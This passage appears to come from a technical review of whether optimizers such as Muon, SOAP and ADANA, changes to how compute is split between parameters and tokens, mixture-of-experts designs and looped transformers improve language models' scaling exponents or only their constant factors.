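To test the rules, Qiu and colleagues tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model of 190 million parameters. AdamW reached a loss of 3.236 nats, and the other three reached 3.175 to 3.178. They then used the rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of 380 million, 640 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The compute multiplier over AdamW stayed near 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo.

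When the learning rate and weight decay were held constant across widths, the speedups vanished quickly. Applying only one of the two scaling rules worked better, but the speedups still shrank with scale. Scaling both settings as 1/width works well for AdamW, but it cut Muon's multiplier at 1.4 billion parameters to below 1.1, about the size of the gain that the earlier benchmark reported for its largest models.

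Qiu and colleagues also halved and doubled the learning rate and the weight decay on the larger models. None of these changes lowered the loss by more than the noise, which they put at 0.1 percent, or about 0.003 nats. However, the best learning rates fell slowly as the runs grew longer, and the researchers warn that the rule may break down at larger scales.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters provides a separate check. A constant token multiplier should lower Muon's best ratio by the same factor at every budget. Qiu and colleagues estimated best ratios of 9.6 for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, a factor of 1.3, which fits a multiplier of 1.4 fairly well. But across the three budgets behind these estimates, the factor fell from 2.0 at the smallest to 1.6 at the middle one and 1.2 at the largest. Each estimate is rough because the loss is so flat around the best ratio, so this fall is only weak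 evidence that Muon's advantage shrinks.

### Comparing the two protocols

Qiu and colleagues copied the model shapes of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Their parameter counts are higher only because they include the embeddings and the final layer. The other choices differ more:

| | *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
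| Width and depth | 512 to 1,536, 32 layers | Same |
| Training length | 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla optimum | 20 tokens per parameter |
| Batch size | At least 0.4 million tokens | 0.12 million tokens |
| Context length | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Settings for the largest model | Formula fitted to the best values at smaller sizes | muP and 1/width weight decay |
| Muon's coefficient λ | Same at every size | Falls as 1/width |
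| Check on the largest model | Full search, AdamW only | Learning rate and weight decay varied, all optimizers |
| Muon's speedup, smallest to largest model | 1.46 to 1.18 at the Chinchilla optimum | About 1.4 throughout |

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from training length. The benchmark's headline speedup of 1.1 is for training on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which Qiu and colleagues did not test. At the optimum, the benchmark's speedup for the largest model is 1.18, and Qiu and colleagues' is 1.4. Under the benchmark's scaling law for AdamW, this difference is worth about 0.015 nats of loss.

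The difference in how the speedup is calculated explains none of this gap. The benchmark counts extra tokens at a fixed model size, whereas Qiu and colleagues count the extra compute needed when model and data grow together. Applying their method to the benchmark's losses at the Chinchilla optimum gives multipliers that fall from 1.47 to 1.15, much the same decline as with the benchmark's own method. For the largest model, their method requires extending AdamW's curve in a straight line beyond the last measurement. Since the real curve flattens, this should slightly understate Muon's gain.

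Batch size probably doesn't explain the gap either. Large batches favour matrix preconditioning, so the smaller batches Qiu and colleagues used should have reduced their speedups. The two projects also used different text, and nobody has measured how much that contributes to the gap.

The remaining explanation is Muon's settings, most likely its weight decay. The benchmark retuned a setting for larger models only if no single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in all six initial experiments. Those experiments covered widths of 512 to 1,024, so a value of λ that was becoming too large could have passed the test and then raised the loss more at 1,536. If Muon's learning rate had also stayed constant, its weight decay at that width would have been three times too strong relative to the 1/width rule. But the benchmark adjusted Muon's learning rate with model size, and a lower rate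 would have offset some of the excess.

To account for the whole gap, the error in Muon's settings would have to raise the loss by about 0.015 nats, five times the 0.003 nats that the benchmark's check allowed for AdamW. This is possible, since a few wrong choices in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues raised the loss by as much, but showing that it happened would require a full search of Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters.

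### Fixing the size of the weights

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) propose Hyperball, a method that avoids the need to scale weight decay. Three of them also worked on the first benchmark. Hyperball builds on the fact that most weight matrices in a modern transformer sit next to a normalization step, so multiplying a whole matrix by a constant barely changes the model's output. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions among its weights.

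The size of the matrix still affects training, because it determines how far each update turns that direction. Let R be the length of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and U the length of the optimizer's update before multiplication by η. One step turns the direction by an angle of about ηU/R. If momentum is ignored, each update adds about η²U² to R², while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when

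R² = ηU²/(2λ)

and the angle per step is then √(2ηλ). So the independent weight decay ηλ controls how fast the weights turn, which would explain why it matters so much when settings move between model sizes. In one test, Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's learning rate and halved λ. The two loss curves nearly coincided, while the weights they examined settled at about twice the size. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) likewise puts weight decay at the center of learning rate transfer.

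Hyperball sets the angle directly. It scales each update to length ηR, applies it, and then rescales the matrix to its original length R. It works with any optimizer and removes λ for the matrices it controls. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a token multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, which saves about 17 to 23 percent of the tokens. Ordinary Muon's multiplier was about 1.1, as in the first benchmark. Hyperball's lead grew as training went from one to eight times the Chinchilla optimum.

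Wen and colleagues also trained a 130-million-parameter model on up to 128 billion tokens, searching for the best learning rate at each length. Muon had lower loss with Hyperball than without it at every length. The fitted curves level off at 3.065 nats with Hyperball and 3.079 without it. If that difference is real, Hyperball's token multiplier would grow without limit at a fixed model size, but fitted levels are rarely precise enough to establish a gap of 0.014 nats.

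The largest comparison used 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand. To close that gap, AdamW would need about 1.7 times as many tokens under the published Chinchilla fit, or about 2.2 times as many under the first benchmark's scaling law. Either the advantage grew very quickly between 1.2 and 8 billion parameters or, more plausibly, AdamW's settings were not its best.

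Some of Hyperball's gain also doesn't depend on Muon. In a public speed contest for small models, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, and Adam with Hyperball reached a lower loss in 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the two final losses differed by less than 0.001 nats. Comparing Muon plus Hyperball to ordinary AdamW therefore mixes the effects of matrix preconditioning and better step-size control.

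Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, attribute Hyperball's advantage over ordinary Muon mainly to its step sizes. Muon with Hyperball learns more slowly at first but overtakes ordinary Muon later. They recorded how far Muon with Hyperball turned the weights at each step, then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to match. This reproduced part of the slow start and late lead. On this account, Hyperball is largely a better learning rate schedule, and ordinary Muon could get much of the same benefit with the right schedule. That supports the view that ordinary Muon's small gain at 1.2 billion parameters was partly due to its settings.

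Hyperball still requires scaling rules. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) varied training length from 10 to 166 billion tokens and found that the best learning rate under Hyperball falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.32, from about 0.015 to 0.006. It also derives that the rate should fall inversely with the square root of the number of layers, which would be an 11-fold drop from 4 to 512 layers. Wen and colleagues, using a different architecture, found that the best rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 over that range.

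With its scaling rules in place, Muon with Hyperball had a compute multiplier of 1.58 over ordinary Muon at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the multiplier grew steadily with compute. That growth could reflect a better exponent, or it could come from the same kind of tuning error that may have made Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink. The rules listed for the ordinary Muon baseline adjust the learning rate for width and depth but not for training tokens. If the baseline's best learning rate also falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.32, the ratio of the rate used to the best rate about doubles with each tenfold increase in tokens.

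### Larger models and very large batches

In NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters, much larger than those in these experiments. Training runs used 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The usual batch was 25 million tokens, about 200 times that of Qiu and colleagues, and the largest was 100 million. Such batches let developers spread the work over more chips, but they leave fewer training steps for the same amount of text. Muon and SOAP tolerated these large batches better than AdamW did.

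Muon's gains do not come entirely from larger batches. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW when both used 25 million tokens per batch. Muon also scored higher on a hard test of general knowledge (58.2 against 54.5) and on mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), while the coding averages were equal. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and still had the lower loss, but it scored worse on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

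But even 25 million tokens is a large batch and may already favour Muon. A mixture-of-experts model partly weakens this effect because each expert, the part of a layer that handles only some of the tokens, processes a fraction of the batch, about 1.2 million tokens on average in the 30-billion-parameter model. The layers that every token passes through still receive the full batch. The study doesn't include a comparison at a few million tokens per batch, which would show how much of Muon's lead remains.

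The tuning may also have put either optimizer at a disadvantage. The NVIDIA team carried AdamW's learning rates over to Muon by matching the typical size of the updates and kept λ at 0.1 for every model. Qiu and colleagues found that this way of matching does not preserve Muon's best learning rate across widths, and *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports a similar failure for the method without muP-style corrections. Muon's settings may therefore have been worse than AdamW's. But AdamW's averaging constants stayed the same as the batch grew, which may explain its poor results with the largest batches.

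The study also found a fault in SOAP that appears only at scale. The reference code updates SOAP's coordinate axes infrequently, and each update leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, the outdated axes caused oscillations. A model with 621 million parameters recovered from them, but one with 8 billion diverged. Updating the axes at every step with the current gradient removed the loss spikes. Tests of the original code alone would have shown SOAP's advantage disappearing as models grew, for a reason unrelated to its scaling exponent.

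### What remains open above 10 billion parameters

No one has compared Muon and AdamW on dense models above 10 billion parameters with each optimizer's hyperparameters tuned separately. The 72-billion-parameter model had only 8 billion active parameters, and the NVIDIA team did not convert its losses into a compute multiplier. The careful searches stop at about 1.4 billion parameters, which is too small to tell whether the speedup stays constant at 1.4x or shrinks with scale.

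A larger test would have to be very precise. In a run the size of Chinchilla's, a token multiplier of 1.4 would lower the loss by about 0.014 nats under the published fit, and a multiplier of 1.1 would lower it by about 0.004. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to tune both optimizers to within a few thousandths of a nat of their best loss. In the invented example above, a learning rate wrong by a factor of two would raise the loss by half the difference between those two reductions.

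## Momentum schedules whose advantage grows with the length of training

Muon and SOAP change how an optimizer turns gradients into an update, and their measured advantage over AdamW mostly stays constant or shrinks as models grow. Momentum schedules change how far back the optimizer's average of past gradients reaches. In theory, their advantage grows with the length of training, and experiments on small language models partly support this.

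### Why a fixed memory stops helping

Momentum replaces the latest gradient g with a running average m. Each step computes

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g

A gradient from k steps ago has a weight proportional to β^k, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. This number, the optimizer's memory, is 10 steps with the common setting β = 0.9.

When batches are small, the underlying gradient hardly changes within 10 steps, so the average works much like plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a different learning rate. This is a constant-factor change, as in the quadratic model.

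Longer runs benefit from a longer memory because, late in training, most of the remaining error lies in flat directions, where the signal in each batch is weak and becomes clear only when averaged over many batches. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) looked for the best fixed memory at several training lengths for a model with 51 million parameters. When they made training 128 times longer, Muon's best memory rose from 20 steps to 640. But in the longest of these runs, the retuned memory lowered Muon's loss by only 0.0036 nats compared with a memory of 50 steps. Any fixed memory is a compromise, because a value long enough for the end of a run is too long for the beginning.

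### A memory that grows

The alternative is to let β approach 1 during the run:

β(t) = 1 − δ/(δ + t)

With δ = 8, the memory is about an eighth of the steps taken so far, or 100 steps at step 800 and 10,000 at step 80,000. To benefit from the longer memory, the optimizer also has to give the average more influence as training goes on. In its simplest form, the update is

parameters ← parameters − γ·(g + α(t)·m)

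where γ is the learning rate and α(t) is the weight on the average. Nesterov's accelerated method has this form, with α(t) growing in proportion to t. Over the rest of a long run, a gradient that arrives at step t then moves the parameters roughly α(t) times as far through the average as it does directly. At step 10,000 this factor is more than 1,000. It also multiplies the noise from small batches, which makes training unstable.

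The remedy is to make α(t) grow more slowly:

α(t) = (1 + t)^(1−κ)

The damping exponent κ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weight on the long average of gradients grows. At κ = 0 the weight grows as fast as in Nesterov's method, and at κ = 1 it doesn't grow. At κ = 0.85 it reaches only about 4 by step 10,000. Since a gradient at step t counts about t^(1−κ) times, t steps make about as much progress as t^(2−κ) steps of SGD. Increasing SGD's learning rate over time could not achieve the same effect, because the rate would soon exceed the stability limit set by the direction of highest curvature. The long average avoids this by spreading each gradient's contribution over many steps.

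### A better exponent in a solvable model

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) works out how much damping momentum needs in a linear regression on random features, trained with small batches of fresh examples. The curvatures fall as i^(−p), as in the quadratic models described earlier. Ferbach and colleagues proved that momentum with any fixed β leaves SGD's exponents unchanged, but momentum whose memory grows during training improves them if p is above 1 and the damping is right.

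One stable choice is to divide the weight on the average by the number of parameters N, but then the average has no noticeable effect for the first N steps. Early training needs less damping than this, because only about t^(1/p) directions matter after t steps. Dividing by that number instead gives a schedule with exponent κ = 1/p. A smaller κ eventually makes training diverge, and a larger one reduces the speedup.

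With κ = 1/p, the data exponent rises from w to w·(2 − 1/p). For the values used earlier, p = 1.25 and w = 0.28, it rises to 0.336, and the compute exponent g rises from 0.156 to 0.171. The compute multiplier over SGD grows by a factor of about 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute. Accelerated gradient descent with exact gradients would give a factor of 2.4, so the damping that controls the noise removes much of the gain.

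The gain also depends heavily on the data. When p = 1, as Zipf's law implies in Kunstner and Bach's word-pair model, κ is 1 and the method is no better than SGD. Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any method of this kind can improve the exponent when p is below 1, and how to measure p for real problems.

They also tested the method on language models built from two-layer LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture. Training diverged when κ was below 0.6. The compute exponent was better than SGD's for κ between 0.6 and 0.9, and the same as SGD's from 1.0 upward. These results match the theory's pattern, but they compare the method with SGD rather than AdamW, which developers use in practice.

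### ADANA

Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, combined the growing memory with AdamW's rescaling of each parameter. Each step of the resulting optimizer, ADANA, computes

m ← β(t)·m + (1 − β(t))·g

v ← β(t)·v + (1 − β(t))·g²

parameters ← parameters − s(t)·[γ·(g + (1 + t)^(1−κ)·m)/(√v + ε) + λ(t)·parameters]

Here γ is the peak learning rate, s(t) is the schedule that lowers it during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The average of squared gradients, v, has the same growing memory as m. If its memory were short, v could shrink almost to zero for a parameter that rarely receives a gradient while m still included old gradients, making the update very large. The weight decay λ(t) falls roughly as 1/t.

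Ferbach and colleagues compared ADANA with AdamW, Muon and AdEMAMix on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter and batches of 65,536 tokens. They tuned learning rates on models of up to 664 million parameters and extrapolated them to the larger ones. At the largest scales, ADANA with κ = 0.85 had a compute multiplier of up to 1.4 over AdamW, or about 29 percent less compute. Part of this gain comes from the weight decay schedule, which alone improved AdamW by about 10 percent. Against AdamW with that schedule, ADANA's multiplier was a little over 1.3.

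ADANA's multiplier grew with scale when κ was 0.85 or higher, but shrank when κ was 0.8 or lower. The advantages of Muon and AdEMAMix also shrank with scale. ADANA's trend therefore depends on κ, much as Muon's depends on how its learning rate and weight decay scale.

### Growing savings without a better exponent

A growing multiplier suggests a better exponent, but Ferbach and colleagues did not find one when they fitted the losses. They used a broken power law, which adds a steep term that matters mainly at small scale to a shallow one that dominates at large scale:

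L = E + k₁·C^(−g₁) + k₂·C^(−g₂)

C is in petaFLOP-hours, or units of 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. All optimizers share the fitted irreducible loss E = 0.106.

| Optimizer | k₁ | Small-scale exponent g₁ | k₂ | Large-scale exponent g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.405 | 0.211 | 2.68 | 0.030 |
| ADANA | 0.404 | 0.217 | 2.64 | 0.030 |
| Muon | 0.404 | 0.217 | 2.65 | 0.029 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.404 | 0.218 | 2.64 | 0.029 |

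The large-scale exponents are nearly identical, so Ferbach and colleagues conclude that ADANA shifts the curve without making it steeper. Its savings can still grow with scale, as they also found. Calculated from the rounded coefficients in the table, ADANA's multiplier over AdamW is about 1.1 at 0.01 petaFLOP-hours, 1.3 at 1 and 1.5 at 220, the size of the largest run. It then levels off at about 1.65. At small scale, the steep term makes loss fall quickly with compute, so AdamW needs little extra compute to close the gap. Once the steep term has faded, closing a similar gap takes much more. On this reading, ADANA is a constant-factor improvement that reaches its full size only at larger scale.

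However, the fits do not rule out a better exponent. Two exponents that both round to 0.030 can differ by about 3 percent, which is enough to make the multiplier grow by 8 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted irreducible loss is also suspiciously low, since the Chinchilla fits put it at 1.7 to 1.8 nats, although on different text. With a single power law and E = 1.042, the exponents are 0.075 for ADANA, 0.074 for AdamW and 0.073 for Muon. This order agrees with the trends in the multipliers, but the single power law fits the losses less well. The study therefore shows that the multiplier grows with compute up to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but does not establish that it will keep growing.

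Ferbach and colleagues also collected compute exponents from earlier research. Most of the exponents from fits that don't subtract an irreducible loss lie between 0.048 and 0.052, despite differences in data, architecture and training recipe. For GPT-4, they read points off OpenAI's published plot and got 0.067 without subtracting an irreducible loss and 0.120 after subtracting one.

This agreement is weaker evidence for a universal exponent than it seems, because even a recipe with an exponent of 0.052 instead of 0.050 would have a compute multiplier that grows by almost 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. The clearest difference between recipes in the survey is between CompleteP, a rule for carrying settings over to deeper models, with an exponent of 0.056, and muP, with 0.051. Because CompleteP mainly corrects how settings scale with depth, this could be another case of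 tuning errors changing the slope of the baseline's curve.

### Training far past the Chinchilla optimum

If the theory carries over to transformers, ADANA's advantage should be easiest to see when a model of fixed size trains for much longer. Everett and Qiu tested this with AdamW, ADANA, Muon and SOAP. They trained models with 51, 124 and 253 million parameters at Chinchilla ratios of up to 256, 32 and 8, respectively. The longest runs used about 260 billion tokens, or more than 5,000 per parameter. They tuned the learning rate for every optimizer, model size and training length, and increased the weight decay coefficient with the square root of the Chinchilla ratio.

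Muon's token multiplier over AdamW stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 across most of the range, and SOAP's stayed between 1.3 and 1.7. SOAP's multiplier rose to about 1.9 for the smallest model at a ratio of 128, so it may grow further in very long runs. Wen and colleagues had found that the speedups of matrix methods grow with data, but over a much shorter range.

At a Chinchilla ratio of 2, Muon needed about 0.6 times as many tokens as ADANA to match its performance. But ADANA's fitted token exponent was larger than Muon's or SOAP's, and at the highest ratios it overtook Muon and became competitive with SOAP. These results are for a version of ADANA with falling weight decay and a "momentum cooldown", which shortens the momentum's memory near the end of training as the learning rate approaches zero.

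ADANA's improvement over AdamW was close to what the theory predicts. With κ = 0.85, the number of tokens AdamW needs to match ADANA should grow as ADANA's token count to the power 2 − κ, or 1.15. The measured powers were 1.20, 1.16 and 1.15 for the three models, from smallest to largest. A power of 1.15 means that the token multiplier grows by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase in tokens. However, the theory compares a simpler method with SGD, so it does not directly predict ADANA's advantage over AdamW. The match also depends on the training recipe. Without the cooldown and with constant weight decay, the powers were 1.15, 1.06 and 1.03. The decline from the smallest model to the largest may reflect model size, or the shorter range of training lengths for the larger models.

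A token multiplier can also grow because one optimizer has a lower limiting loss at fixed model size, even if the exponents are equal. Everett and Qiu tested this explanation by refitting the curves with different assumed gaps between the two optimizers' limiting losses. ADANA's exponent stayed higher than AdamW's for every gap that fitted the data reasonably well. This is the most direct evidence so far that an optimizer can improve the data exponent of a language model, but each configuration had only one seed, and the largest multipliers depend on extrapolating AdamW's curve beyond its longest run. The study also covered only three small model sizes, so it provides little evidence about what happens as models grow.

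### What a better data exponent is worth

Even a real improvement in the data exponent b produces a smaller improvement in the compute exponent g. In the earlier example, raising b from 0.28 to 0.30 with a unchanged raised g only from 0.154 to 0.159. By the formula for M(C), the compute multiplier then grows as C^0.038, which is about 9 percent for each tenfold increase in compute and a factor of 1.7 over a millionfold increase.

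By the same calculation, ADANA's results could mean that the multiplier grows by between about 4 and 19 percent per tenfold increase in compute. The higher figure assumes a power of 1.15, which would raise b from 0.28 to 0.322. The lower figure assumes a power of 1.03, the lowest that Everett and Qiu measured.

These figures assume that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the theory, ADANA's advantage depends on the number of steps, but developers often use larger batches for larger runs, so steps grow more slowly than tokens. With the 25-million-token batches of NVIDIA's Muon experiments, a run of 1 trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps, fewer than Everett and Qiu's smallest model took at a Chinchilla ratio of 32. The number of steps may also explain why ADANA started behind in their study but ahead in the earlier one. They used batches eight times as large,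 so their smallest model took about 1,900 steps at the Chinchilla optimum, while a model of similar size in the earlier study took about 14,000.

When Everett and Qiu varied the batch size while keeping the total number of tokens fixed, ADANA's loss began to rise at batches of about 130,000 tokens, whereas AdamW's stayed near its best up to about 520,000. But larger batches have less noise, so ADANA needs less damping. In preliminary tests with batches of about 520,000 tokens, Ferbach and colleagues found that κ = 0.75 worked better than 0.85 and that ADANA's multiplier still grew with scale. Neither study tested batches of several million tokens, where the harm from taking fewer steps might outweigh the benefit of less noise.

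## Architectures and compute allocations that change the slope

Evidence that better optimizers improve language models' scaling exponents is mixed, but some changes outside the optimizer do produce a compute multiplier that grows with scale. The largest such effect comes from splitting compute differently between parameters and tokens, with no new training method.

### Correcting the split between parameters and tokens

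In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. (The exponent of 0.88 that Porian and colleagues reproduced is the same group's result for a fixed batch size.) Gundlach and colleagues worked out what this rule costs if the published Chinchilla fit is correct. Substituting the rule's N and D into the fit gives

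L = 1.69 + 28,738 · C^(−0.248) + 20.3 · C^(−0.076)

The first exponent is 0.73 × 0.34 ≈ 0.248 and the second is 0.27 × 0.28 ≈ 0.076. The size penalty falls quickly because models grow quickly, but the data penalty's exponent is only about half the 0.154 that the best split achieves. The sum of the two penalties is not a power law, because its slope falls from 0.166 at 10^18 FLOP to 0.098 at 10^23 and approaches 0.076 as the data penalty becomes the larger term.

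Let X be the compute with which the best split matches the loss of a run of compute C that follows the 2020 rule. At large scale only the data penalty matters, so X solves

k · X^(−0.154) = 20.3 · C^(−0.076)

X therefore grows as C^0.49, and the multiplier C/X grows as C^0.51, a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. With the exponents of the corrected Chinchilla fit, the multiplier grows as C^0.45. The table uses the published fit and keeps both penalties.

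| Compute under the 2020 rule | Multiplier from correcting the split |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.07 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.01 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 |

Around 10^19 FLOP the two rules give similar model sizes, about 270 and 230 million parameters, so an experiment at that scale would have given almost no reason to correct the 2020 rule. At 10^23 FLOP the 2020 rule gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the published fit gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler formula that drops the size penalty. It yields only about 3 at 10^23 FLOP, where that penalty is still 13 percent of the reducible loss.

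With slopes this far apart, the compute multiplier depends on which run's compute is held fixed. A run with the best split needs only a seventh of the compute to match a 2020-rule run that uses 10^23 FLOP. If the run with the best split uses 10^23 FLOP instead, it matches a 2020-rule run with about 26 times the compute.

The correction removed a mistake that grew with scale. It didn't give transformers a new exponent, because anyone who chose the right compute split could already get 0.154, and correcting the split brings no further gain once it is right. It is also uncertain how much the correction helped in practice, since for many models nobody outside the developer knows which rule determined the model's size.

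### LSTMs and long contexts

The 2020 paper also compared transformers with LSTMs, older recurrent networks that store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. Transformers had the better exponent in model size. Chen and colleagues, following that paper, attribute this to transformers' use of long contexts. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly, whereas an LSTM can use only what its memory has kept. This limit plausibly matters more as models improve, because once a model has learned the short-range patterns, more of its remaining error depends on distant text.

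It may also explain why Hestness and colleagues found no change in slope in 2017, because the two language-model architectures they compared were both recurrent and shared the limit. But very long contexts can't be the whole explanation, since Gundlach and colleagues later found compute exponents of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs using sequences of only 128 tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

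Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with a set of networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active for every token.

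*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) predicts that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and beyond 10^25 FLOP the factor would exceed 40. The predictions are based on over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, so the figure for 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation.

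Their fitted exponents support only a small part of that growth. The data exponent is higher for mixture-of-experts models (0.147 against 0.127), but the exponent in total parameters is lower (0.115 against 0.126). Together these give mixture-of-experts models a compute exponent of 0.0645 against 0.0632, a difference of 2 percent. The multiplier therefore grows by about 5 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, or by about a quarter between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP.

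Some of the remaining growth comes from a design choice that changes with the budget. Krajewski and colleagues split each full-sized expert into smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, keeping the number of active parameters constant. The best number of pieces per expert rises from 16 to 64 over this range. The router also takes a smaller share of the compute in wider models.

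The predicted doubling is also sensitive to small errors. The multiplier less than doubles when recalculated from the rounded coefficients, rising from about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP to about 28 at 5 × 10^25. Because the exponents are so small, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss changes the multiplier by about 17 percent. The fit's irreducible loss of 0.47 nats is also far below the Chinchilla values, which lowers both exponents.

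Aidan Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, predicting that dense models would outperform mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training length. Clark's group had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which left the largest ones badly undertrained, and a shortage of data hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. So the apparent scaling disadvantage of mixture-of-experts models came from a poor allocation of compute, like the one in the 2020 rule.

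A larger test with a common irreducible loss also found a small improvement. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted one formula in which both exponents, a and b, depend on the number of experts. The compute exponents (g) in the table are calculated from g = ab/(a + b).

| Experts per layer | Exponent in active parameters, a | Data exponent, b | Compute exponent, g |
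|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.0944 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.0967 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.0976 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.0981 |

Going from a dense model to 32 experts raises the data exponent by 35 percent, but the parameter exponent falls and cancels most of this, so g rises by only 4 percent. The fit implies a multiplier of about 2.9 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.5 at 10^22.

This experiment handled two common sources of error well. All models shared the same irreducible loss, and the learning rate followed a rule that included the number of experts. When Ludziejewski and colleagues left the number of experts out of that rule, it gave learning rates that were clearly too high for 32 experts. But they published no error bars for the exponents, and 4 percent is less than the uncertainty that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the Chinchilla exponents.

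*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and also found that the advantage of a given design grows as a power of compute. Its fits left out the irreducible loss term, but that omission tends to hide a growing advantage rather than create a false one.

The formula predicted a compute multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a very sparse design. To test this, a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion were trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted multiplier at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show that the multiplier grows with scale.

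Theory gives less reason to expect a better exponent. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derived upper bounds on the error that have the same exponents as the dense model's when size is measured in active parameters. In this analysis, routing mostly shifts the constants. These are worst-case bounds, so real models could still scale better if their experts specialize. *SMELT* (2026) combines experts with layers that the model applies repeatedly, and uses a scaling law in which sparsity affects only the constant factor. Chen and colleagues report that this design saves a growing share of compute, but they used proprietary data.

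### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues designed their September 2026 study to separate exponents from constants. They divided the transformer into three groups of layers: a prelude that reads the input, a core that the model can apply several times, and a coda that produces the output. They then changed one feature at a time:

- The boundary operator is the normalizing step mentioned earlier. It acts between the groups, and the signal it adds back is the prelude's output.
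- Looping applies the core twice with the same weights. An untied version gives each pass its own weights.
- Model growth starts with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through training. In the untied version, the new passes begin as copies of the trained core.

They trained a series of models for each design, from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The standard transformers had 120 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The table's last column gives the increase in g that each rise in the multiplier implies. The values for the two designs with shared weights at 10^18 FLOP, and for the one without growth at 10^20, come from their reported ratios to the untied designs.

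| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | Implied increase in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower shape | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2% |
| Operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 | 3% |
| Operator, two passes, untied weights | 1.19 | 1.34 | 3% |
| Operator, growth to four passes, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 | 4% |
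| Operator, growth to four passes, untied weights | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4% |

Direct fits are consistent with this. With the irreducible loss held equal, untied growth raised the compute exponent by about 5 percent on each of two collections of web text, from 0.1113 to 0.1168 on the first and from 0.1095 to 0.1146 on the second. The standard error of each slope on the first collection was below 0.001, excluding tuning errors.

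Untying the weights and making the network deeper improved only the constant. Chen and colleagues judge that improvements to the constant are generally more common than improvements to the exponent, and they count Muon's gain over AdamW as an improvement to the constant.

The result depends on having tuned each design separately. With the standard transformer's settings, the boundary-operator variant's loss rose by 0.0078 nats in a small model and its multiplier stopped growing. By contrast, holding the learning rate constant across model sizes hurt the standard transformer most, which exaggerated the gains of the looped and grown models.

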